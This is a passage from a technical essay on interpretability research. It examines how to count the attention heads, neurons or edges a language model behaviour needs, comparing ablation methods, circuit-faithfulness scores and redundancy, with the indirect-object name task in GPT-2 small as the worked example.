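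The number of heads that lower the margin when removed alone also varied with model size. It was 70 at 0.6 billion parameters, 48 at 1.7 billion, 89 at 4 billion and 103 at 8 billion. Gao and Gao attribute a wider spread in larger models to the bound. But they screened 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the two larger ones, so the smallest model had the highest proportion of such heads.

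### Can three amplified readers replace seventeen?

If the readers differ only in strength, amplifying a few of them should have the same effect as using all 20. Gao and Gao tested this by scaling up the outputs of three readers.

| Intervention | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers doubled | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Three random heads doubled | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Other 17 readers removed | −0.89 | −0.50 |
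| Other 17 removed, three readers multiplied by four | −0.46 | −0.44 |

The third row is strong evidence against a small mechanism with spare copies. If the three were sufficient and the other 17 were copies, removing the 17 would have almost no effect.

The last row is also evidence against the idea that the heads are interchangeable and their effects add up. If effects grew in proportion to the amplification, multiplying by four would add three times as much as doubling, or 1.20 nats for rare-word labels and 0.75 for symbols. That would more than offset the loss of the other 17 heads. Instead, multiplying by four recovered 0.43 nats for rare-word labels and 0.06 for symbols, and multiplying by eight made the results worse.

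Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack. Saturation is another possible explanation, because amplifying a head strongly may push later layers into states they don't process well. Multiplying the three readers by eight lowered the margin even with the other 17 in place, so later layers clearly can't use unlimited amplification. Testing several groups of three readers could help separate the explanations, since a group that carried the missing information should recover more at the same strength.

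Taken together, these results suggest that in-context labelling in Qwen3-4B depends on many contributions that are neither full copies nor interchangeable shares.

### How 189 heads outperform the whole model

Gao and Gao also ran a keep-only test. They replaced every head outside a chosen set at the last position of the prompt and left earlier positions intact. The test therefore counts the heads needed to look up and write the answer, but not those needed to store the examples.

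They began with 67 heads that had a role in their account, then added 12 that had small effects of their own, for a total of 79 of the model's 1,152 heads. The table gives the margins, calculated from the reported changes, with the share of the intact margin in brackets.

| Heads kept | Replacement | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 | Average | 0.88 (77%) | 0.33 (60%) |
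| 79 | Resampled | 0.67 (59%) | 0.27 (49%) |
| 189 | Average | 2.76 (242%) | 1.48 (269%) |
| 189 | Resampled | 2.40 (211%) | 1.44 (262%) |
| None | Resampled | 0.19 (17%) | −0.14 (−25%) |

Gao and Gao summarise the result for the 79 heads as about 60%. They found the other 110 by switching to labels with meanings, such as "animal" and "food". On these prompts, the heads with roles in their original account preserved only about a quarter of the part of the margin that follows the examples. The extra heads include reader heads that copy ordinary words but barely matter when the labels are arbitrary symbols, so the number of heads needed depends on which kinds of label the behaviour includes.

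The 189 heads exceed 100% because the heads outside the set lower the margin overall. Suppose that all the helpful heads in a model add P and all the brakes subtract N. A set that contains helpful heads worth p and brakes worth n preserves a share of

(p − n) / (P − N)

If the helpful contributions total P = 3 and the brakes subtract N = 2, the full model's margin is 1. A set that has no brakes and is missing a third of the helpful contributions still has a margin of 2, or 200% of the full margin. If the pass mark is 80%, a set with no brakes needs only 0.8 of the 3 helpful units. Leaving out brakes can therefore make a sufficient set look both complete and small.

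The results for separate groups of layers fit this explanation. With the 189 heads kept, removing the other heads in layers 20 to 27 raised the rare-word margin by 0.99 nats, and removing those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.65. Removing the other heads in the first 20 layers lowered it by 0.17. These changes add up to 1.47 nats, most of the 1.62 by which the margin with the 189 heads exceeded the full model's under average replacement.

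Researchers disagree on how to score such a set. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two scores from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, that summarise faithfulness over circuits of many sizes. The area under the faithfulness curve rewards circuits that overshoot 100%, while the distance between the curve and 100% penalises them. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* points out that the distance score counts against a method that correctly identifies negative components, because the method puts them in the circuit early, which lowers the circuit's margin.

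*Query Circuits* (2025) proposes a score for single prompts that treats deviations in both directions equally:

1 − min(|model's score − circuit's score| / |model's score − score on a corrupted prompt|, 1)

The formula gives 1 for an exact match and 0 once the deviation is as large as the model's whole effect. If we apply it to Gao and Gao's average margins under resampling, with the no-heads result in place of the corrupted prompt, the 79 heads score 0.51 for rare-word labels and 0.59 for symbols. The 189 heads score 0 for both. The formula therefore favours the smaller set, although a test with a minimum score would favour the larger one.

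Even if a set only has to reach a minimum score, the experiment doesn't establish that the behaviour needs 189 heads. Gao and Gao didn't run the conditional test from Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, which checks whether a head matters after others have been removed. The set also contains brakes, and leaving them out would probably raise the score further. For the computation at the last position, 189 is an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient set, which may be much smaller.

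### When the replacement value decides the result

In another version of the keep-only test, Gao and Gao replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text. When they kept only their original 67 heads, the rare-word margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79 nats. It was −0.83 with a random set of the same size and −0.82 with no heads kept. For symbols, the named heads did slightly worse than the random ones.

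The random set shows that the test failed, because it couldn't distinguish any set of heads from any other. Without this control, the result would suggest that the 67 heads are useless and that the behaviour needs far more. The ordinary-text averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' own outputs than averages over the task's prompts were. Replacing the outputs of about a thousand heads with ordinary-text averages gave the later layers inputs unlike any they had received before. Makou and colleagues used a stricter random-set control, comparing each of their 75 copying circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all of its random sets.

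A smaller mismatch also changed Gao and Gao's results. They had two versions of each prompt, with different pairs of labels, and at first they resampled from the other version. Both versions assign labels to the same sentences in the same way, so the replacements could contain useful information. The 79 heads appeared to beat the full model by 0.49 nats on symbol labels. When Gao and Gao instead resampled from a different prompt with the same pair of labels, the heads fell 0.28 nats short of the full model.

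Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in the 26-head name circuit, for which Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87%. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and the median was well above 100% when the circuit specified token positions. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Ablating at every position also lowered the score, and some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

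A circuit's score also depends on whether we average the margins before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the average margins gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two shares, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave much higher scores for the name circuit. The scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but often not on individual prompts.

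### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried, and only this damage shows how much the model needs the component. Spoofing is the harm done by the value that replaces the component's output, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model in an unfamiliar state.

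Optimal ablation is meant to reduce spoofing. It replaces a component's output with a constant chosen by gradient descent to keep the model's output as close as possible to the original. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about any particular prompt. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the median component's effect under optimal ablation was 11% of its effect under zero ablation, 18% under resampling and 33% under mean ablation. A component can therefore look three to nine times as important under the usual methods.

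Suppose the pass mark is a maximum allowed distance from the full model's output. Optimal ablation uses ideal constants, so the distance is never larger than with zeros, averages or independent resampling, and every set that passes under those methods also passes under optimal ablation. Switching from one of them to optimal ablation therefore can't enlarge the smallest sufficient set, increase the number of individually necessary components or shrink the smallest breaking set. This guarantee doesn't cover pass marks based on the margin, or replacements taken from a matched prompt, which can carry information about the original.

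Li and Janson found the expected improvement. Among circuits with 1,000 edges for the name task, the best circuit under optimal ablation was 32% closer to the full model than the best under matched-prompt replacement, 62% closer than the best under mean ablation and 88% closer than the best under resampling.

Circuits that researchers found by hand also compare better under optimal ablation. The best circuit with as many edges as the hand-found name circuit had an error only 29% lower, whereas under the other methods even smaller circuits had errors 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing made the hand-found circuits look worse than they were. However, ablating most of a model this way adds many fitted constants. These constants can't indicate which name is right, but they may adjust the remaining components to work well without the rest, which would make a small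 circuit look more self-sufficient than it is in the intact model.

*MIB* also includes optimal ablation as an option for finding circuits. It calculates the best constant for removing each component alone, then uses those constants for every circuit. Li and Janson instead adjust the constants together with the circuit. Reusing constants takes less compute, but the best constant for removing one component may not be the best when hundreds are removed, so the guarantee about set sizes doesn't apply to *MIB*'s version.

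### How the pass mark changes both counts

At a pass mark of 50%, Gao and Gao's 79 heads pass on rare-word labels under resampling but narrowly fail on symbols. With averages instead of resampling, they pass on both. At a pass mark of 80%, they fail in all four cases.

The number of individually necessary heads also depends on the pass mark and the intact margin. Ablating the most important single head in Qwen3-4B lowers the margin by 0.14 nats. If the intact margin is the reported average of 0.68 nats, 79% remains, and the head is necessary at a pass mark of 80%. But the figure that shows the single-head results gives the margin as 1.3 nats, in which case 89% remains and the head is unnecessary. A claim that no single head is necessary therefore needs both a pass mark and the intact margin on the same prompts.

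*GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, looked for the smallest circuits that preserved at least 80% of performance. It tested sizes in steps of 10,000 edges, so a circuit that needed 10,001 edges would count as 20,000. Since 10,000 edges were less than 1% of the total, the circuits look small as a share of the model, but the number of edges they need is uncertain by thousands. One circuit also preserved performance on a second task better than the circuit found for that task, so the first circuit to pass the threshold isn't necessarily the best one of its size.

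A circuit may pass on a single prompt and then fail as it grows. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that a small circuit can match the full model on one input by coincidence while computing something quite different on other inputs. Adding edges may bring the circuit closer to the model's general behaviour but further from its output on that input. Reporting the first size that passes would make the mechanism seem smaller than it is.

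### Errors that lead to "few" and to "many"

Three errors make a behaviour seem to need too few components:

- **Treating weak single effects as irrelevant.** Llama's brakes were almost invisible one by one, but removing 24 of them raised the margin by 1.90 nats.
- **Assuming that a large joint effect means spare copies.** Removing 17 of Qwen3-4B's 20 selected readers cost 0.89 nats on rare-word labels, so the remaining three were not a complete mechanism with 17 copies.
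- **Accepting any score above the pass mark.** The 189 heads reached 211% on rare-word labels because the test removed brakes, and a surplus of this kind can hide missing helpful heads.

Three other errors make it seem to need too many:

- **Using a replacement that breaks the model.** With averages from ordinary text, the 67 named heads did no better than random ones, which would wrongly suggest that the lookup needs most of the model.
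- **Counting damage from the replacement as importance.** For the median component in Li and Janson's experiment, two-thirds of the effect under mean ablation disappeared with a better constant.
- **Combining heads from different versions of the task.** Many of the 110 heads that Gao and Gao added for meaningful labels barely matter when the labels are arbitrary symbols.

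## Which count best measures the size of an explanation?

In a redundant model, the question of how many components a behaviour needs has several correct answers, even with a sound replacement value and a fixed pass mark. Suppose a model contains ten identical chains of three components, and any one chain can produce the behaviour on its own. The four main counts then range from 0 to 30.

| Count | Question it answers | Value for ten chains of three |
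|---|---|---|
| Individually necessary components | Which single failures would stop the behaviour? | 0 |
| Smallest breaking set | How many components must someone remove to disable it? | 10 |
| Smallest sufficient set | How many components does one working mechanism need? | 3 |
| Union of minimal sufficient sets | Which components could matter after some kind of damage? | 30 |

With only one chain, the counts would be 3, 1, 3 and 3. Adding the other nine chains doesn't change how any chain works, and it leaves only the size of the smallest sufficient set unchanged. If an explanation is an account of how the model produces an answer, this is a good reason to measure it by the smallest sufficient set. The other counts are more useful for predicting what happens when someone edits or damages the model.

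### One working mechanism

Researchers can run, trace and test a sufficient set by itself. The smallest size of a sufficient set is also well defined, even when many different sets have that size. Chen, Jin and colleagues found that very different edge sets can each perform the name task, which undermines any claim to have found "the" circuit. Their finding is less of a problem for a claim about size, because ten different circuits of three components each still support a size of three.

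The main danger in searching for the smallest set is finding a route that the intact model may not use. The search keeps whatever produces the right answer under the test, so it will select a shortcut over the real mechanism if the shortcut is smaller. The three-edge set for the name task may be such a shortcut.

Researchers often try to rule this out by removing the set from the full model and checking that the behaviour breaks. A real mechanism can fail this check, because removing one of the ten chains changes nothing even if the model normally uses all ten. An artificial route can also pass it, as the three-edge set does.

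A more informative test is to work out how the set produces the answer and then use that to predict what the intact model will do on new prompts. Wang and colleagues' account of the name circuit passed such a test on prompts that repeat the right name.

### Single points of failure

Knocking out one component at a time leaves everything else in place, so the model stays close to its normal operation. Individually necessary components also take little compute to find, and they help show how fragile a behaviour is. But their count is zero for the ten chains, even though the model uses components to produce its answer.

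Biologists met the same problem when they looked for the smallest set of genes that can keep a cell alive. Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016), in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, started from a bacterium with 901 genes and disrupted its genes one at a time to see which it could lose. They couldn't delete all the individually dispensable genes together, because some pairs of genes could perform the same essential function, and the cell needed one gene from each pair. Their final genome had 473 genes. They kept some of these only so that the cell would grow reasonably fast, so the count also depended on the minimum growth rate they accepted.

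Single knockouts can also pick out components that only correct the effects of other components. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to illustrate this kind of dependence. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who survives by ducking. The hiker ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

A model can have the same structure. Suppose that head H adds 4 to the margin, head A subtracts 3, and head B reads A's output and adds the 3 back. Removing B alone leaves a margin of 1, so B is individually necessary at any pass mark above 25%. Removing A doesn't change the margin, because B then has nothing to correct. H alone gives the full margin of 4, so the smallest sufficient set has one member, even though two heads (H and B) are individually necessary. B is needed to explain why the intact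 model doesn't fail, but a reader can understand where the answer comes from without it.

### Components that every task needs

A component may also be necessary for a task because the model needs it for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions.

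For each task, they took 1,000 prompts and used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on each prompt. They kept the top 10% of components for each prompt. The task's circuit consisted of the components that they had kept for at least half of its prompts. They then set each circuit to zero and calculated a specificity gap:

accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

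The table gives results for two ways of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The figures are medians over models and tasks.

| Components | Method | Specificity gap (percentage points) | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
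| Single neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

When circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were much more task-specific, but they shared few neurons from one prompt to the next. On the name task, removing the neuron circuit unexpectedly left accuracy unchanged, either because other neurons compensated or because the method had picked the wrong ones.

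The lack of specificity comes largely from shared MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. One head attends mostly to the start of the text, and the other two attend to the words that matter for each task.

Li and Subramani removed whole circuits, so strictly speaking their results are about breaking sets. But an MLP block that every task needs would also count as individually necessary for each task. Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by leaving all MLP layers on and counting only attention heads.

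The scoring may make the circuits look less specific than they are. An answer counted as correct only if it was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so general damage to the model's language ability would count as failure on every task. If removing any of the circuits brings accuracy close to zero, the accuracies will differ little even if the circuits do different things. Measuring the margin between the right answer and one wrong answer might separate the tasks better.

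The circuits depended more on the method of estimating importance than on the task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined components, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23%.

Researchers can leave shared machinery out of the count by starting from a base that already contains some of it. Chang and Bergen argue that researchers should test a circuit's sufficiency by adding it to a small subnetwork they already understand, rather than to an empty model. They suggest using subnetworks that predict the next token from the current token alone. These need about 10 million parameters regardless of the model's size, and the largest share is in the first MLP layer. The size of the name circuit would then be how much we have to add to this base to get the right name. But the result depends on the base, so researchers would have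 to agree on one before they could compare sizes.

### Predicting the effects of damage

Researchers use "completeness" in two senses, which can give different circuit sizes. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it still matches the full model after the same components are removed from both. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead calls a circuit complete if ablating it has the same effect as ablating the entire model.

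In the ten-chain model, a circuit of 12 components can be sufficient and, in the second sense, complete. It contains one whole chain and one component from each of the other nine, so removing it disables every chain. But completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense requires all 30 components, just as it required both chains in the two-chain model.

A circuit that is complete in Wang and colleagues' sense is the most useful one for anyone who plans to change the model. Developers who want to remove a dangerous ability, for example, need to know which components would take over after the first removal. The smallest breaking set gives only the minimum number of components they have to remove. It is a poor measure of a mechanism's size, since removing any one component breaks a single chain of a hundred.

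A complete circuit is a flawed measure of an explanation's size because it grows with every backup. An eleventh chain would raise the count from 30 to 33 without changing the model's answer on an ordinary prompt. It is also hard to decide when to stop adding backups, since one of the 26 heads in the name circuit qualified only when twelve others were missing. A complete circuit describes how the model would respond to many kinds of damage, most of which never occur in normal use.

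### Is an idle backup part of the explanation?

Ablation experiments rest on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Mueller traces this idea to David Hume and David Lewis, and philosophers have long known that it has trouble with redundancy. In another of Hall's examples, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In the version called overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same moment, and the bottle would still have broken if either one had missed. In the version called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, but most people would say that Suzy broke it and Billy didn't.

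Active copies are an example of overdetermination, and dormant backups are an example of preemption. Mueller classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption, and argues that simple ablation would find the main component but miss its backup. However, ablation would find the main component only if the backup compensates for it incompletely. With a full backup, ablation would miss both.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation, as Halpern states it in *Actual Causality* (2016), matches the common judgement about Suzy and Billy. It lets us hold some events as they actually happened while we change others. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because if we take it away, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, whichever actual events we hold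 fixed.

The corresponding experiment in a language model is Gong and colleagues' freezing test, which ablates the main component while holding the backup at its normal output. A backup that is normally idle stays idle, so the model loses the answer. The main component is therefore a cause of the answer, while removing the idle backup changes nothing. If two copies are both active, then under the definition the pair is the cause and each copy is part of it.

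An explanation of an undamaged run should include active copies but leave out idle backups. Idle backups instead explain why the answer survives when the main component fails. The documented backup heads in GPT-2 small fall between the two cases, because they already supply 22% of the margin in the intact model. The explanation of the run should include this normal contribution but not its increase after a knockout.

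It is uncertain how common true overdetermination is. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in large language models, and that several causes of the same effect often add up. When they do, each cause has a measurable effect of its own. Chen, Yang and colleagues later reported OR gates in GPT-2 small that may be examples of true overdetermination, but the effects of the readers in the in-context learning study seem closer to adding up.

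Mueller also rejects the argument that missing some redundant components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so methods that miss redundant components would bias conclusions about what the model represents, as well as undercount its components.

### Do the counts agree in sparse models?

If redundancy makes the counts differ, they should differ less in models with less redundancy. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over more neurons than necessary.

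Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The comparison used 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Each circuit was the smallest one found that reached a target loss when everything else in the model was replaced with its average over the training text. The components were single neurons, single channels within attention heads, and single channels that a layer reads from or writes to in the residual stream, all much smaller than whole heads. The circuit for closing strings had 12 components and 9 connections.

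Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as sufficient and also as necessary, because removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance. Each circuit is therefore both a sufficient set and a breaking set. If the test is monotonic, every other sufficient set must share at least one component with the circuit. So these models lack at least the kind of redundancy found in the ten-chain model, where a single chain is not a breaking set because the other nine still work without it.

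However, removing the whole circuit at once doesn't show that each component is individually necessary. The model could have a second route that shares a component with the first, and removing the whole circuit would disable both. The pruning method also left some components in the circuits that had almost no effect on the loss, and the researchers removed these by hand in the three circuits they studied closely. The number of individually necessary components could therefore be lower than the circuit size.

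Their account of one circuit also correctly predicted mistakes by the full model. The circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text so far. A very long list should dilute this average, and the full model did make mistakes on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. However, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the models' true computations. If that is right, part of the 16-fold difference may come from the pruning and not from how the models work.

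*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits activity instead of weights. Its model of children's stories has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only the eight most active can contribute at each token. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. It kept 95% of that probability when all but 11 neurons were set to zero, and 20% when only those 11 were. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the probability. The median size of these circuits was 12 neurons.

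The 11 neurons thus come close to being both sufficient and a breaking set, but the 95% figure overstates how much of the behaviour they preserve. The probability of "eat" fell from 98% to about 93%, so its log-odds against all other words fell from 3.9 to 2.6. Measured in log-odds, the 11 neurons preserve 67% of the behaviour, and they would not be sufficient if the threshold were 80%.

### Does repeating a part make an explanation longer?

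Gao and colleagues found some redundancy even in their sparse models. In the bracket circuit, two attention layers wrote almost the same signal for the nesting depth to the same residual channel. When they replaced the later layer's contribution with a linear function of the earlier one's, the loss on training text rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. They concluded that the later layer was only amplifying the signal, so they removed its contribution from the circuit and scaled up the earlier one to compensate, in effect counting the two components as one.

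The same reasoning suggests that ten copies of a function shouldn't make an explanation ten times as long. Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe what a head does. Identifying that head among the 144 in GPT-2 small takes about 7 more bits, for a total of 507. If ten heads do the same thing, we describe the function once and then identify the ten heads. There are about 8 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose ten heads from 144, so identifying them takes about 49 bits. The total is 549 bits, or 8% more than for one head. Ten heads with ten unrelated functions would need more than 5,000 bits.

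This saving is available only if the copies are interchangeable, which researchers have to test. Gao and colleagues warn that merging and rescaling components can hide superposition, in which one component carries several features at once. The readers in Qwen3-4B, for example, may not all carry the same information. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small also differ from one another, and calling them all "backup name movers" shortens the description partly by leaving out these differences.

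It therefore makes sense to report both the number of distinct functions and the number of places where the model carries them out. The name circuit has 7 functions, carried out by 26 heads. Readers need the first number to understand the method and the second to edit the model. The two numbers can differ a lot even in a sparse model. The main description of the bracket circuit covers six channels, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons.

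Mueller raises a related objection to theories that define a cause as whatever shortens the description of its effect. Such a theory can pick out variables that describe the effect well but are not part of the process that produces it. A short description counts in an explanation's favor only after experiments have shown that its parts produce the effect.

The length also depends on how far back the explanation goes. An earlier study of Pythia-70M found a feature that promotes the next item in a numbered list, but its circuit didn't show where this feature came from. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target. The new search found a chain of earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers, then to increasing sequences. It also found features for numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the texts used.

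Adding everything upstream would soon make the explanation unreadable. Mueller recommends prioritizing the components that shorten the description of the whole program most, and using varied prompts to filter out components that matter only for a few inputs.

### Averaging over contexts

Each of the four counts gives special weight to certain contexts, such as the intact model or a model with almost everything off. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages over all of them. Switch on the components one at a time in a random order, and record how much the score rises when component i comes on. The average rise over all possible orders is i's Shapley value. In terms of v(S), the share of the behaviour that survives when only the set S is on, it is

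φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of components and |S| is the size of S. If v is 0 with everything off, the values add up to 1, so they divide the whole behaviour among the components. Redundant components also get credit, unlike in single knockouts. In the ten-chain model, each of the 30 components gets 1/30.

But the Shapley value measures each component's share of the credit and doesn't tell us how many components the behaviour needs. These three toy models have identical Shapley values:

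| Three components | Shapley values | Individually necessary | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three required | 1/3 each | 3 | 3 |
| Each supplies a third, 60% pass mark | 1/3 each | 0 | 2 |
| Any one is enough | 1/3 each | 0 | 1 |

We could turn the shares into a count by dividing 1 by the sum of their squares, which gives the number of equal shares that would have the same sum of squares. This count is 3 for all three models, so it doesn't distinguish a mechanism with three parts from one part with two spares. Negative heads, which lower the margin, make the count meaningless. For example, if two heads each add 3 to the margin and a third subtracts 2, the shares are 0.75, 0.75 and −0.5, and the formula gives 0.73 components.

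The Shapley value also gives credit to idle backups. Suppose that in an ordinary run head A supplies the full margin and head B is idle, but B would supply 75% of the margin if A failed. If A is switched on first, it adds 100% of the margin and B adds nothing. If B is switched on first, it adds 75% and A adds the remaining 25%. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, which gives A 62.5% of the margin and B 37.5%.

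The Shapley value also depends heavily on badly damaged models, because it gives equal total weight to every number of components already on. For GPT-2 small, half of the weight falls on cases in which at least 72 of the other 143 heads are off, and the model's behaviour may then have little to do with how it normally works. Estimating the value also takes a lot of computation, since a sample of 1,000 random orders would need about 143,000 tests, each over the whole set of prompts. The Shapley value is therefore a reasonable way to rank components when researchers expect many kinds of damage, but it is not a compromise between the counts.

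### Reporting a count for the name task

For an ordinary run of a model, the size of the smallest sufficient set is the best of these measures, as long as other evidence shows that the intact model uses that route. Researchers should list idle backups separately and say which components share a function. Current results, such as those on the name task, are still far from this standard.

| Count | Best figure for GPT-2 small | Evidence |
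|---|---|---|
| Individually necessary heads | No settled figure | Depends on the pass mark; removing all three name movers together costs only about 5% of the margin |
| Smallest breaking set | At most 11 heads at a 70% pass mark | Removing the name movers and the eight documented backups leaves 49% of the margin |
| Smallest sufficient set | At most 13 heads | These heads alone come within 0.1 of the full margin of 3.56 |
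| Smallest sufficient set, judged by output probabilities | At most 9 heads | ACDC's circuit at one threshold |
| Complete circuit | 26 heads so far, still incomplete | Removing some sets of heads makes the circuit and the model differ by up to 87% of the full margin |
| Distinct roles | 7 | Wang and colleagues' grouping of the 26 heads |

Readers of a claim such as "the task needs 13 heads" need to know which count it gives and whether the number is a proven minimum or only the smallest a search has found. If the test is monotonic, a lower bound like the one Hadad and colleagues derive from breaking sets would turn the single number into a range. Readers also need to know the replacement value, the pass mark, the prompts, which components stayed on throughout, and whether a score well above the full model's counts as a pass. Testing a random set of the same size is an especially useful control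 because it shows whether the test can distinguish between circuits. Removing the circuit on an unrelated task is another, because it shows whether the circuit is specific to the original task.

For the name task, a careful claim might be: "On prompts from 15 templates, with mean ablation and all MLP layers on, 13 heads are enough to keep the margin within 0.1 of the full model's. Fewer may be enough. At least eight other heads can partly replace three of the 13, so we can't predict from this circuit what the model will do if those three fail."
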